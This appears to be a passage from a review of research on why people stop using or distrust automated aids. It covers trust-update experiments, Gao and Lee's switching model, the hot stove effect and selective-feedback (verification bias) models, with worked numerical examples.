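Not everyone behaved as the model predicts. Some people's trust swung widely throughout, and four participants reported very low trust almost all the time, even though the alerts were mostly right. Guo and Yang suggest that such differences may come from people's general readiness to trust machines, in which case some participants may have distrusted the system from the start rather than in response to its errors.

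The fitted weights are also limited as evidence of bias because they describe ratings of trust, which can differ from beliefs about reliability. Someone who rates her trust in a drone at 75 out of 100 may know that it is right 90% of the time. Participants also rated how reliable they thought the drones were after every trial. Those reliability ratings would have made a better test of bias, but Guo and Yang fitted the model only to the trust ratings.

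### Measuring each rise and fall

*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* reports an experiment designed to measure how much each success and failure changes trust. Seventy-five adults looked at 150 pictures for two seconds each. They then completed 40 trials in which they chose which of two pictures they had seen before. On each trial they gave a first answer, saw a recommendation from an automated aid, gave a final answer and learned whether it was correct. They then rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group. Participants knew that it was imperfect, but not how often it was wrong.

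The average change in trust depended on all three answers:

| First answer | Aid's advice | Final answer | Change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

Two other combinations were too rare to analyse. In trials with the same first and final answers, an error by the aid moved trust about three times as far as a success did. An unbiased learner would show about the same ratio. Under the delta rule, an error moves an estimate of 0.70 by 2.3 times as much as a success, and an estimate of 0.80 by four times as much. The larger drops in this experiment are therefore no evidence that people gave errors extra weight, although the paper takes them as further evidence that failures have a greater impact.

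The ratings at the end of the experiment are more direct evidence. They averaged 57 for the aid that was right 70% of the time, 74 for the 80% aid and 82 for the 90% aid, all below the aid's reliability. If these were estimates of reliability and had settled by the last trial, the Beta model would imply that people gave errors between 1.4 and 2 times as much weight as successes. Either assumption could be wrong. The top of the scale meant complete trust in the aid, which isn't the same as expecting it to be right every time, and trust may still have been changing after 40 trials.

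A low trust rating can also be reasonable when errors have serious consequences. Someone whose navigation system works on 95% of journeys but sends her the wrong way down a motorway on the other 5% should not trust it much, even if she estimates its reliability perfectly.

The students in the vessel experiments estimated reliability itself, and the rule that best described most groups gave errors no more weight than successes. But none of the other rules tested gave errors extra weight either, so the comparison doesn't rule out a bias toward weighting errors more heavily.

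The picture experiment found two other effects that a simple estimate of reliability can't explain. One is outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by how things turned out. When people had first answered correctly and the aid then gave wrong advice, their trust in it fell by 5.0 points if they followed the advice and by 3.7 if they kept their own answer. The aid had made the same kind of error in both cases, but people lost more trust when following it made their answer wrong.

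Some of this difference may not be a bias. People are more likely to follow bad advice at moments when they trust the aid more, and under the delta rule an error lowers trust more when trust is higher.

The other is a contrast effect, in which people judge the aid against their own performance. Correct advice raised trust by 1.9 points when the person's first answer had been wrong and by 1.2 when it had been right. Wrong advice seemed to lower trust more when the first answer had been right, but this difference was small enough to be due to chance. The contrast effect resembles the easy-error effect. A question that a person gets right alone is probably easy, so she may take the aid's success on it as weak evidence of skill.

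### People who favour algorithms

Not all studies have found an aversion to algorithms. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found across six experiments that laypeople followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm than from a person. Participants still gave too little weight to advice in general, so people can prefer a machine's advice to a human's and yet underuse it.

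The admissions study fits this result, because 65% of the people who had seen no forecasts chose the model. People may well begin with a good opinion of algorithms and lose it when they see one make mistakes. But other factors also influence their choice. In the same study, about a quarter of those who had seen the model err still bet on it, and over a third of those who had never seen it err chose their own forecasts.

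Dietvorst and colleagues also compared people's choices in all five studies with their confidence in each forecaster. Most people who were equally confident in the model and the human chose the human, especially if they had seen the model's forecasts. Giving errors too much weight can explain why someone's confidence in a machine falls to match her confidence in a person, but not why she then prefers the person.

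## The view that disuse is a choice between machine and self, with inertia

An operator who leaves a machine off usually has to do its work herself. Her decision therefore depends on how well she thinks she and the machine would each do it. It may also depend on what she did last time, because switching takes effort and people tend to carry on as they are. On this view, distrust leads to disuse only when it pushes trust below self-confidence, and disuse can continue after trust has recovered.

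### Trust minus self-confidence

Lee and Moray published the main evidence for this view in 1994, using the simulated pasteurization plant from their earlier work. Participants ran the plant for two hours a day over three days, as Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues (2001) describe in *A Framework of Automation Use*. They could again switch its subsystems between automatic and manual control, and one subsystem failed from time to time in either mode. Participants rated their trust in the automation and their self-confidence in running the plant by hand.

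Gao and Lee (2006) report in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation* that three things predicted how much operators used automatic control: the difference between their trust in it and their self-confidence, how much they had used it before, and a personal bias towards one kind of control. Operators rarely used automatic control for only part of a trial. They tended to use it throughout if they trusted it more than themselves, and not at all if they trusted it less.

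This comparison between trust and self-confidence helps explain why trust ratings alone predict use so poorly. Suppose one operator rates her trust in the machine at 0.80 and her self-confidence at 0.90, while another rates his at 0.60 and 0.50. He uses the machine and she doesn't, although she trusts it more. A researcher who recorded only trust and use would conclude that trust discourages people from using machines.

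Dzindolet and colleagues report that participants seldom changed how they controlled a subsystem during a session, even after it had failed. A fault could therefore lower someone's trust without changing what they did. This may partly explain why a change in reliability affects trust ratings more than it affects use.

Patton found a similar pattern when she had people manage a simulated warehouse. Those with higher trust and lower self-confidence used the automation more. Making the task harder didn't change how much they used it, but it didn't change their self-confidence either. That fits the idea that people compare their trust in the machine with their confidence in themselves, because a harder task should then make them use the machine more only if it makes them doubt themselves. In a second experiment, people looked for hostile ships at four levels of difficulty, and their use of automation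 differed between the easiest and hardest levels.

### Three sources of disuse

If disuse is the result of a choice, it can go wrong in more than one way. Beck, Dzindolet and Pierce (2002), in *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse*, distinguish three kinds of error:

- In a recognition error, the operator doesn't realise that she has a choice. A pharmacist who checks prescriptions by hand because she doesn't know her software can do it makes this error.
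- In an appraisal error, she knows about both options but misjudges how useful one of them is. She may underrate the machine or overrate herself.
- In an action error, she knows which option has the better expected outcome and chooses the other one.

More accurate information should correct an appraisal error but not an action error, so it is important to know which one caused a given case of disuse. An experiment that Dzindolet and colleagues describe shows how hard it can be to tell.

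Participants viewed about 200 slides of terrain for three quarters of a second each. About half the slides showed a soldier in camouflage. Participants said whether they had seen a soldier and how confident they were, then saw an automated detector's answer. At the end, some of them learned how many errors they and the detector had made. Everyone then chose whether to earn coupons for their own decisions or the detector's on ten randomly chosen trials. Each correct decision earned 50 cents in cafeteria coupons.

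Among people who had learned that the detector was far better than they were, 81% still chose their own decisions. In a similar experiment by Moes and colleagues, 67% of students ignored an aid after learning that it had made half as many errors as they had.

These look like action errors, since the participants could see the totals, but they had little money to lose. If someone was wrong on 20% of the slides and the detector on 10%, choosing the detector would give her one more correct decision in ten, worth 50 cents. She might gladly give that up to rely on her own judgement, in which case her choice was hardly a mistake. When participants in one of the experiments explained their choices, 23% said they trusted the aid less than they trusted themselves. Some of them may have doubted that the totals were a good guide to the next ten trials.

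Dzindolet and colleagues' later work gives some support to that second reading. According to *Trusted Autonomy and Cognitive Cyber Symbiosis*, disuse disappeared when participants received continuous feedback on how the aid's performance compared with their own. People who liked deciding for themselves, even if it meant doing worse, would have had no reason to change their minds. It seems more likely that participants had formed an opinion of the detector over 200 slides, and that one total at the end was not enough to change it. If so, much of this disuse came from appraisal errors.

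### How Gao and Lee model the choice

Gao and Lee modeled how an operator compares trust with self-confidence from one moment to the next. They extended decision field theory, Busemeyer and Townsend's general account of how a preference builds up until it is strong enough to produce a choice. The extended model has four steps.

**Belief.** The operator has a belief, $B$, about the machine's capability, $C$. If she can see how the machine is performing, her belief moves towards its latest performance:

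$$B_n = B_{n-1} + \frac{1}{b_1}\,(C_{n-1} - B_{n-1})$$

This is the delta rule with a learning rate of $1/b_1$. The value of $b_1$ depends on how clearly the interface shows what the machine is doing. When $b_1$ is 1, her belief jumps to the latest performance, and when $b_1$ is 10, it moves a tenth of the way.

If she can't see how the machine is performing, her belief drifts back towards the one she started with, $B_0$:

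$$B_n = B_{n-1} + \frac{1}{b_0}\,(B_0 - B_{n-1})$$

Her belief quickly returns to its initial value if $b_0$ is small, and stays close to its latest value if $b_0$ is very large. Her belief about her own manual performance follows the same two rules.

**Trust and self-confidence.** Each moves a fraction $s$ of the way towards the matching belief. For trust, leaving out a term for random variation,

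$$T_n = (1 - s)\,T_{n-1} + s\,B_n$$

A small $s$ means that trust has a lot of inertia.

**Preference.** Her preference for the machine is her trust minus her self-confidence.

The operator switches to manual control when her preference for automatic control falls below $-\theta$ and back to automatic control when it rises above $\theta$. Between these thresholds, she stays in her current mode.

Whether an operator can see a machine's performance while working by hand depends on the machine. In Gao and Lee's examples, an air traffic controller can watch a radar display even when he isn't acting on it, but nobody can find out how well a photocopier sorts pages without letting it sort some.

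### What one fault does

Suppose a machine normally performs at 0.80, the operator's trust in it is also 0.80, and her self-confidence stays at 0.70. In this example, $s$ is 0.2, $b_1$ is 1, and there is no random variation. The threshold is zero, so she always relies on whichever she trusts more, the machine or herself.

The machine now fails completely on one trial, which counts as a performance of 0. Her trust drops to 0.8 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.64. That is below her self-confidence, so she takes over by hand. The machine works normally from then on.

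If she can still see the machine's work, her trust rises to 0.8 × 0.64 + 0.2 × 0.80 = 0.672 after one trial, 0.698 after two and 0.718 after three, and she goes back to using it.

If she can't see its work, the result depends on what happens to her opinion in the meantime. The simplest assumption is that her trust stays exactly where it was. It then remains at 0.64, and she never goes back. Gao and Lee's rule gives different answers, because her belief drifts towards its initial value, here 0.80, and her trust keeps following her belief:

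| Trials since the fault | She sees the machine's work | Hidden, trust stays put | Hidden, Gao and Lee's rule with $b_0$ = 1 | Hidden, Gao and Lee's rule with $b_0$ = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.640 | 0.640 | 0.640 | 0.640 |
| 1 | 0.672 | 0.640 | 0.672 | 0.515 |
| 2 | 0.698 | 0.640 | 0.698 | 0.418 |
| 3 | 0.718 | 0.640 | 0.718 | 0.344 |
| 10 | 0.783 | 0.640 | 0.783 | 0.165 |
| 50 | 0.800 | 0.640 | 0.800 | 0.483 |
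| 108 | 0.800 | 0.640 | 0.800 | 0.702 |

With $b_0$ at 1, her belief returns immediately to 0.80, so she goes back to the machine as soon as she would have if she had kept watching it. With $b_0$ at 50, she stays away for 108 trials. The last thing she saw was a complete failure, so her belief starts at zero and climbs very slowly. Her trust falls towards that belief for 11 trials before it starts to recover. It is a little odd that one fault keeps lowering her trust for so long after she stopped looking. A less transparent interface would weaken this effect, because with $b_1$ at 2 the fault would lower her belief only to 0.40.

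First impressions also have a surprisingly large effect under this rule. Suppose an operator initially expected the machine to perform at 0.50 but learned from long experience that it performs at 0.80. After a fault leads her to switch to manual control, her good experience counts for less the longer she stays there, and her belief and trust drift back to 0.50. That is well below her self-confidence of 0.70, so without random variation she never returns to automatic control.

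### How small differences become lasting ones

A threshold above zero makes operators slower to stop using a machine but also slower to return to it. Gao and Lee found that a threshold of 0.27 fit their data. In the example, the fault leaves the operator's preference at 0.64 − 0.70 = −0.06, so with that threshold she would keep using the machine.

But suppose a series of faults does drive her to manual control. Even if she then sees all of the machine's good work and her trust recovers fully to 0.80, her preference rises only to 0.10, below the 0.27 she needs to switch back, so she keeps working by hand. A colleague with the same trust and self-confidence who never met those faults goes on using the machine, and only their histories explain the difference.

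In the full model, this split would eventually end, because random variation in her trust and self-confidence would push her preference past the threshold.

A split can last much longer when the machine's performance is hidden. This example again uses a threshold of zero and assumes that trust stays constant while the machine's work is out of sight. Two operators start with trust of 0.80 and self-confidence of 0.70, and both meet a partial fault. During the fault, the machine performs at 0.35 for the first operator, whose trust falls to 0.71, and at 0.25 for the second, whose trust falls to 0.69.

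The operator at 0.71 keeps using the machine, sees it recover, and is soon back near 0.80. The operator at 0.69 takes over by hand and never learns that the machine has recovered. A year later, a manager would find a committed user and a committed non-user, and might well attribute the difference to their characters, although it arose only because one of them experienced a slightly worse fault.

Working by hand may widen the gap because it gives people practice. In the study Gao and Lee used to test their model, participants' self-confidence rose considerably when they controlled the plant manually during automation faults. If the second operator's self-confidence rises from 0.70 to 0.80, even a full view of the machine's work can't raise her trust above that level. If practice has really made her that good, though, she loses nothing by leaving the machine off.

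Conversations between colleagues may not even out such differences. In *Modeling Automation Trust Diffusion in Teams*, Renata and Lee (2026) simulated teams whose members learn both from their own experience with the automation and from talking to each other. The members' trust did not settle at similar levels, which Renata and Lee say agrees with data from human participants. They point out that researchers have generally assumed that trust converges over time, but that the studies behind this assumption last only hours or days.

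They call this contingent behaviour, meaning that small disturbances lead to different endpoints, as they did for the two operators above. In convergent behaviour, people end up in much the same place whatever happens along the way. They are mainly concerned with long missions such as deep space exploration, which give a crew plenty of time to drift apart. A simulation can only show that conversation need not bring people together. Long studies of real teams are needed to find out how often they split over a machine.

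### How much support the model has

Gao and Lee compared their model with data from one study, in which 24 people ran the pasteurization plant for 38 four-minute trials. Faults affected automatic control at some times and manual control at others, and grew larger over the trials. Some participants heard a continuous sound that changed with the plant's state, and others heard unrelated noise.

The model accounted for 74% to 79% of the variation in how people used automatic control, depending on the condition. Its predictions of trust correlated with the ratings at 0.73 to 0.90. Self-confidence was harder to predict, with correlations of 0.47 to 0.86, partly because one participant's self-confidence collapsed when a fault began.

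These are good results, but the model has six parameters, and Gao and Lee set several of them by fitting the model to the same data. They argue that using six is justified because each represents a particular psychological process and one of them, the threshold, depends on another. They also accept that the model needs testing on other tasks.

Their tests of different parameter values are more informative than the overall fit. The model accounted for 79% of the variation in the condition where it did best. Setting the threshold at zero reduced this to 6%, because the simulated operators kept switching back and forth within a trial, which real operators hardly ever did. Removing the inertia of trust by setting $s$ at 1 reduced it only to 77%.

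The data are strong evidence that people are reluctant to switch, but they hardly show that slow changes in trust are the cause. An operator may form a new opinion of the machine within seconds and still not bother to act on it. The reluctance in this study also kept people in one mode for four minutes at a time, so a model that captures it may not explain why someone avoids a machine for months.

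The data constrain $b_0$ even less. This parameter determines how trust changes when the operator can't see the machine's performance. Gao and Lee tried values from 1 to ten billion and found almost no difference in the fit. Every trial began under automatic control, so participants could see how the automation was working each time. The parameter affected only their self-confidence, since they couldn't see how well they would do by hand until they tried it. The evidence is therefore about equally compatible with the last two columns of the table, in which the operator either returns after three trials or stays away for 108.

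The model is also hard to apply because it requires knowing how capable the machine and the operator really are. In the plant, the experimenters controlled the faults and could work this out. Outside a laboratory, people often don't know a machine's true capability, and Gao and Lee doubt that a single number can describe it for a complex system.

A single number also leaves out how harmful errors are. The original decision field theory accounts for risk through the value people place on each possible outcome. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that Gao and Lee's model does the same, but it replaces those values with the difference in capability. A machine that fails rarely but disastrously could therefore get the same score as one that fails often but harmlessly, although few operators would treat them alike.

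The model also leaves out workload. In Patton's third experiment, perceived workload influenced how much people used the automation, as did changes in the gap between trust and self-confidence. An overwhelmed person may switch on a machine she considers worse than herself. The model also treats reliance as a choice between on and off, whereas Lee and See note that it often comes in degrees. For example, a driver can leave lane-keeping on while holding the wheel firmly.

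Gao and Lee used the model to suggest why trust and use recover quickly after a fault in some studies and slowly in others. They simulated two machines that broke down and then returned to normal, one whose work operators could always see and one whose work they could see only while using it. The simulated operators went back sooner to the machine whose work they could always see. This is a plausible explanation of the conflicting results, but those studies also differed in their tasks and faults. A direct test would use the same machine and the same fault for everyone, but hide the machine's work from half the participants while they worked by hand.

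## The view that disuse cuts off the evidence that would correct it

People who stop using a machine often stop finding out how well it works. A driver who follows a navigation system learns whether its route was quick, but if she takes her own route, she never learns how long the other would have taken. This is selective feedback, in which people learn outcomes only when they make a certain choice. It can make distrust last even in someone who gives errors no extra weight, doesn't overrate her own ability and switches methods readily. She may have learned correctly from everything she saw but stopped using the machine before she had seen enough.

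### The hot stove effect

Denrell and March (2001) gave the best-known account of this problem in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, calling it the hot stove effect. The name refers to Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and never sat on one again, even a cold one (retold in *A Carnegie perspective on intermittent risk taking in entrepreneurship*). People avoid options they think are bad, so they don't discover when they have underestimated one. If they overestimate an option, they keep choosing it, and further experience corrects their estimate.

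Suppose an aid is right in 80% of cases and an operator in 70%. She tries the aid three times and gives it up for good if its record is below 70%. Two right answers out of three is only 67%, so the aid has to get all three right. The chance of that is 0.8³, or 51%, so there is a 49% chance that she gives up an aid that is more accurate than she is.

A colleague applies the same rule to an aid that is right in only 60% of cases. It has a 22% chance (0.6³) of passing his trial, and if it passes, he keeps using it. By the hundredth use, its record has a 96% chance of having fallen below 70%, even counting the three early successes. If he checks the record then, he will probably drop the aid. So about half of operators with the better aid stop using it permanently, while only about 1% of those with the worse aid are still using it after 100 cases.

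Each operator judged the aid by its record, counting errors and successes equally. But if the operators who kept the 80% aid eventually learn its true reliability, while those who quit still believe the last record they saw, the average estimate of its reliability will be only 70%. A researcher who compared these estimates with the aid's true reliability might conclude that people overweight errors. To rule that out, she would have to compare each operator's estimate with the outcomes that operator had seen.

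A longer trial makes it less likely that an operator will drop the better aid, but it costs more when the aid is bad:

| Uses before deciding | Better aid (80%) dropped | Worse aid (60%) kept | Extra errors while trying the worse aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 49% | 22% | 0.3 |
| 10 | 12% | 38% | 1 |
| 20 | 9% | 25% | 2 |
| 30 | 6% | 18% | 3 |

The worse aid passes the ten-use trial more often than the three-use trial because it can make three errors in ten uses and still reach 70%. Denrell and March describe the same trade-off in general terms. People who adapt slowly, or recall their experiences less reliably, are less likely to reject a good option too early but more likely to stay with a bad one.

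Whether it is a mistake to stop using an aid depends on how many cases the operator still has to decide. Suppose she knows that her aid is right in either 80% or 60% of cases and at first thinks both equally likely. After two right answers out of three, the chance that she has the better aid is 47%, and she should expect it to be right 69.4% of the time. If she has only one more case, she would do very slightly better alone. But if she has 1,000 more, trying the aid on 30 of them would lead her to make about three extra errors if it is the worse aid, whereas keeping the better one would prevent about 100. An operator who judges each case separately has no reason to run those trials.

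Operators are most likely to abandon systems with erratic results. For example, two automatic controllers might each save a plant $10 per shift on average. One saves exactly $10 every time, while the other has a 90% chance of saving $30 on each shift and a 10% chance of losing $170. If operators abandon a controller after its first loss, about 88% will have given up the second one within 20 shifts, and none will have given up the first. These operators are only reacting to a loss, but their choices look like a dislike of risk.

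### Using a system less

Most people who lose trust in a machine still use it sometimes. In *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, Denrell (2024) showed that using an option less often is enough to bias people against it.

In his example, a learner tries an option twice, then tries it ten more times if the average result was positive but only once more if it was negative. Suppose the option is a scheduling program that saves an operator time on some days and slows her down on others. The time it saves her each day is normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one hour. After the second round, she averages the results from both rounds.

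If the program saved her an average of an hour a day over the first two days, she uses it for ten more days, and her expected final average is 2/12 of an hour, or ten minutes, saved per day. If she lost an average of an hour a day, she uses it for only one more day, and her expected final average is 2/3 of an hour, or 40 minutes, lost per day. Good and bad starts are equally likely, but bad starts affect her final average more because she collects less evidence afterwards.

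For $k$ first trials, $h$ further trials after a positive start and $l$ after a negative one, the average final estimate is

$$-\frac{\sigma\sqrt{k}\,(h-l)}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,(k+l)(k+h)}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the results. With $k=2$, $h=10$, $l=1$ and $\sigma=1$, this is −0.141 hours, so operators on average come to believe that the program costs them over eight minutes a day. About 59% of them end up with a negative estimate. The bias grows in proportion to $\sigma$, so erratic systems again do worse.

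Denrell proves that the average estimate will be too low for any distribution of results, not just the normal distribution, as long as people take more samples after a better start. He also proves this for learners who follow the delta rule, even when their initial belief is correct.

More use shrinks the bias. If the operator used the program on 200 further days after a good start and 20 after a bad one, her average error would fall from over eight minutes to less than a minute and a half. So someone who still occasionally uses a system they distrust will eventually learn its value, though possibly very slowly.

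An ideal learner would allow for having seen only a few cases. Denrell shows that this removes the bias on average but leaves most learners too pessimistic. He considers Bayesian learners facing many different options, who know that half of the options have a negative true value and combine this correctly with what they see. If they again sample ten more times after a positive start and once after a negative one, 53.4% end up believing that their option has a negative value. With noisier results, the share is 57.7%.

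The average belief is still correct because the pessimists hold milder views than the optimists. The pessimists stopped early and know they have little evidence, so they stay close to their starting belief. The optimists have seen more and sometimes become very positive. In a workplace, most people might be mildly doubtful about a new system while a minority strongly support it. A vote would then give a worse picture of the system than an average of everyone's estimates.

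### How far experiments support the effect

Rich and Gureckis (2015), in *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It*, tested selective feedback. They had 101 people play a beekeeper who could harvest or avoid hives containing 16 kinds of bee. Harvesting earned two cents if the bees were friendly and lost ten if they were dangerous. The dangerous bees had a particular combination of two features, such as striped bodies and double wings. One group found out whether the bees were dangerous only if they harvested, while the other group found out either way. After 64 trials, everyone took a test without feedback.

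People who always learned the outcome chose correctly 81.5% of the time in the test, compared with 71.5% for those with selective feedback. The second group more often relied on just one of the two features and so avoided many friendly bees. Because they no longer harvested from those bees, they could not discover their error.

The same thing could happen to a doctor using a diagnostic algorithm that does badly only with older patients who have diabetes. If she concludes that it fails with older patients in general and ignores it for them, she may not find out that it works well for most of them. Her distrust is specific and has a real basis, but it covers too many patients.

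The effect on people's general impressions was weaker. The group with selective feedback estimated that 35.8% of hives were dangerous, and the other group estimated 28.2%. The true figure was 25%. The difference between the groups could be due to chance, and their earnings didn't differ reliably either.

Researchers disagree about how easily the basic hot stove effect appears in experiments. Denrell considers the experimental support good, and Toyokawa and Gaissmaier (2022), in *Conformist social learning leads to self-organised prevention against adverse bias*, describe the effect as widely observed. But Rich and Gureckis note that the simplest version, in which people avoid a single uncertain option after bad luck, has been surprisingly hard to produce in the laboratory. This may be because people explore when they know they need information. In the first 16 trials of the bee experiment,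 the group with selective feedback harvested more often than the other group, even though this meant more stings.

Missing feedback also explains only part of why people are slow to return to an option. *Patterns of choice adaptation in dynamic risky environments* compared people's choices when an option improved over time and when it got worse. When people saw results only for the option they chose, they made the better choice 44% of the time in the improving condition and 67% in the worsening one. When they saw both results, the figures were 52% and 64%. Full feedback roughly halved the gap, from 23 percentage points to 12. Inertia could explain part of the remaining gap.

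Selective feedback better explains why disuse persists than why it begins. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants turned against the statistical model before they had a chance to avoid it, so missing evidence can't have caused their choice. It could have prolonged their distrust, though, if they had gone on working without the model.

### When the operator still sees the machine's advice

The hot stove effect depends on disuse hiding the machine's performance completely, as in the hidden case in Gao and Lee's model. But many operators see a machine's advice even when they overrule it. De Véricourt and Gurkan (2023), in *Is Your Machine Better Than You?*, modelled a decision maker in this position, such as a doctor who decides whether to do a biopsy after seeing a machine's recommendation.

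Each case has four steps:

1. The case either warrants action or doesn't. It does so with probability $p$.
2. The doctor forms her own judgement and sees the machine's recommendation. Either can be wrong.
3. She combines the two, giving the machine more influence the more strongly she believes that it is better than she is. She acts if the chance that action is warranted reaches some threshold $r$.
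4. If she acts, she learns whether action was warranted and updates her belief about the machine. If she doesn't act, she learns nothing and her belief stays the same.

The machine is one of two types, and the doctor knows how accurate each type is but not which one she has. When its answer differs from hers, she should follow it only if it is the better type. She makes the best choice for the patient in front of her and never does a biopsy just to learn about the machine.

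*Is Your Machine Better Than You?* calls the fourth step verification bias. The term comes from research on medical tests, where doctors often confirm results only for patients who tested positive.

Let $b$ be the doctor's belief that she has the better type of machine, so the odds are $b/(1-b)$. Whenever she learns the truth, Bayes' rule multiplies these odds by the probability of the machine's recommendation if it is the better type, divided by its probability if it is the worse type. Each kind of result moves the log odds up or down by a fixed amount, so the log odds follow a random walk. The average direction of the walk depends on whom she follows, because that determines which cases she can check.

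Suppose 10% of patients have cancer and the doctor does a biopsy if the chance of cancer is at least 10%. She is right about 75% of patients, whether or not they have cancer. The better machine is right about 90% of both groups and the worse one about 60%. Each biopsy changes her odds as follows:

| Machine's advice | Biopsy result | Odds that the machine is better |
|---|---|---|
| Biopsy | Cancer | × 1.5 |
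| Biopsy | No cancer | × 0.25 |
| No biopsy | No cancer | × 1.5 |
| No biopsy | Cancer | × 0.25 |

With these figures, she follows the machine when her belief is above 50% and her own judgement when it is below. With other figures, there can be a middle range of belief in which she uses both. Depending on the figures, she then acts only if both indicate action, or if at least one does.

Say she has the better machine and her belief is 75%, which means odds of 3. She follows its advice to do a biopsy and finds no cancer. Her odds fall to 0.75 and her belief to 43%, so she starts following her own judgement. Next she does a biopsy that the machine advised against and again finds no cancer. The machine was right this time, so her odds rise to 1.125 and her belief to 53%, and she goes back to following it.

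### Doubting a better machine forever

This switching can go on forever because the doctor sees only part of the better machine's record. If she follows its advice for 1,000 patients, she does 180 biopsies, 90 of which find cancer. The machine also correctly advises against a biopsy for 810 healthy patients, but she never checks them. To her, the machine seems to be right only half the time, so her belief in it falls.

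If she follows her own judgement, she does 300 biopsies and sees that the machine's advice was right in 270 of them. Her belief in the machine rises until she trusts it again, and then its false alarms lower her belief. De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that she never settles on either view if action is warranted rarely enough.

Where action is usually warranted, the danger is that the user will trust a worse machine. Suppose a mechanic inspects engines that customers have reported as faulty, 80% of which need opening, and he opens an engine if the chance that it needs opening is at least 80%. The mechanic and the machines are as accurate as their counterparts in the medical example. If he follows the worse machine for 1,000 engines, he opens 560 and finds that it was right about 480 of them, or 86%. The machine also missed 320 engines that needed opening, but he doesn't discover this, so his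 trust in it tends to rise.

If he follows his own judgement instead, he opens 650 engines and sees that the machine was right about only 60% of them, so his belief in the machine tends to fall. The evidence tends to strengthen whichever view he already leans towards, so early luck can determine whether he ends up certain that the machine is better or certain that it is worse.

Two values of $p$ separate these results. Write $x_B$ and $x_W$ for how often the better and worse machines recommend action when it is warranted, and $y_B$ and $y_W$ for how often they recommend it when it isn't. The borderline for each type of machine, where $k$ is $B$ or $W$, is

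$$p_k = \frac{y_k \ln(y_W/y_B)}{x_k \ln(x_B/x_W) + y_k \ln(y_W/y_B)}$$

At this value of $p$, the evidence a person collects by always following that machine pushes the belief neither up nor down on average. In the examples, $x_B$ is 0.9, $x_W$ is 0.6, $y_B$ is 0.1 and $y_W$ is 0.4, so the borderlines are 27.5% and 69.5%:

| How often action is warranted | If the machine is better | If the machine is worse |
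|---|---|---|
| Up to 27.5% | She doubts it forever and regularly overrules it | She learns that it is worse |
| Between 27.5% and 69.5% | She learns that it is better | She learns that it is worse |
| Above 69.5% | She learns that it is better | She may end up certain that it is better |

*Machines can make better decisions than humans* (2023), an account of the work by the business school ESMT Berlin, concludes that people who keep overriding an algorithm need not inherently mistrust machines. The doctor in the first example has no such mistrust, yet she repeatedly overrules a better machine.

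Her mistake is to ignore the patients she doesn't check. Over 1,000 patients, the better machine would recommend 180 biopsies and the worse one 420, so she could eventually tell which she had by counting recommendations. But she treats each unnecessary biopsy as strong evidence that she has the worse machine, which causes many more of them, and doesn't count the patients it advises her to leave alone as evidence that she has the better one. De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that she would always learn which machine she had if she also drew the correct conclusions from unchecked cases. In the medical example, giving those cases more than about 31% of their full weight is enough.

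But this solution requires her to know how common cancer is among her patients and how often each type of machine would recommend a biopsy. An operator with a new system is unlikely to know the second figure. The model also assumes that the machine never changes. The model's results are mathematical proofs, not observations of people, so they show what selective checking can do to a careful learner but not how often it happens.

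### Adding mistrust

De Véricourt and Gurkan add mistrust to the model in two ways. In one version, the doctor gives her own judgement extra weight when she combines it with the machine's advice. Within certain limits, this doesn't change what she eventually learns. She needs a stronger belief in the machine before she follows it, but the evidence still moves her belief in the same directions. Beyond the upper limit, she would sometimes overrule the machine even if she were certain it was better.

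In the other version, she gives too much weight to the machine's errors. Whenever the machine is wrong, her log odds change $\mu$ times as much as an unbiased learner's would, where $\mu$ is above 1. If $\mu$ is 2, one error counts as much as two.

In the medical example, the doctor permanently rejects the better machine if $\mu$ is above about 2.6. At lower values, her own biopsies restore her belief whenever it falls. If action were warranted in 40% of cases instead of 10%, an unbiased doctor would learn that the machine was better. A doctor with $\mu$ between about 1.8 and 2.6 would doubt it forever, and one with $\mu$ above 2.6 would still reject it permanently.

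The ratings in the picture-recognition experiment implied that participants gave errors at most double weight. This is a rough estimate from a different model, but it suggests that permanent rejection in this example would require an unusually strong exaggeration of errors.

### Whether distrust can end by itself

Without strong mistrust, the doctor in this model always gives a better machine another chance, whereas the hot stove effect can end a machine's use permanently. This is because she still sees the machine's advice when she follows her own judgement, and every biopsy she does shows whether that advice was right. An operator who has switched a system off gets no such evidence.

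Whether disuse of an alarm cuts off the evidence about it can depend on whether the alarm stays on. A nurse who distrusts a patient monitor but leaves it on will still notice whether it was sounding when she finds a patient in trouble. If she disconnects it, her opinion of it probably won't change.

Even seeing a machine's advice may not correct distrust of it if people assume they were right in the cases they didn't check. Rich and Gureckis cite experiments which suggest that people who get no feedback may remember a case as if the outcome they expected had occurred. Suppose the mechanic has the better machine but currently follows his own judgement, and he assumes that every engine he leaves closed was fine. Over 1,000 engines, he would count 195 of the machine's recommendations to open an engine as false alarms, although 180 of those engines needed opening. His belief in the machine would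 then tend to fall, and he may never return to it, even though he sees all its advice and doesn't exaggerate its errors.

### Colleagues, compulsory use and retries

Few operators learn only from their own experience. In *Social Learning as a Way to Overcome Choice-Induced Preferences?*, 12 people and six monkeys learned from their own choices and from watching a partner choose. After a bad first outcome, people's learning scores were on average 57% higher when they watched a partner than when they chose for themselves. With only 12 people, the exact figure means little, but none of them learned worse from a partner.

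If five colleagues each give the 80% aid a three-use trial, the chance that all five drop it is 0.488⁵, or about 3%. In the other 97% of teams, at least one person keeps using the aid, learns how good it is and can tell those who stopped. But if the team decides by majority vote right after the trials, before anyone has further results to share, it will drop the aid 48% of the time, almost as often as one person alone (49%).

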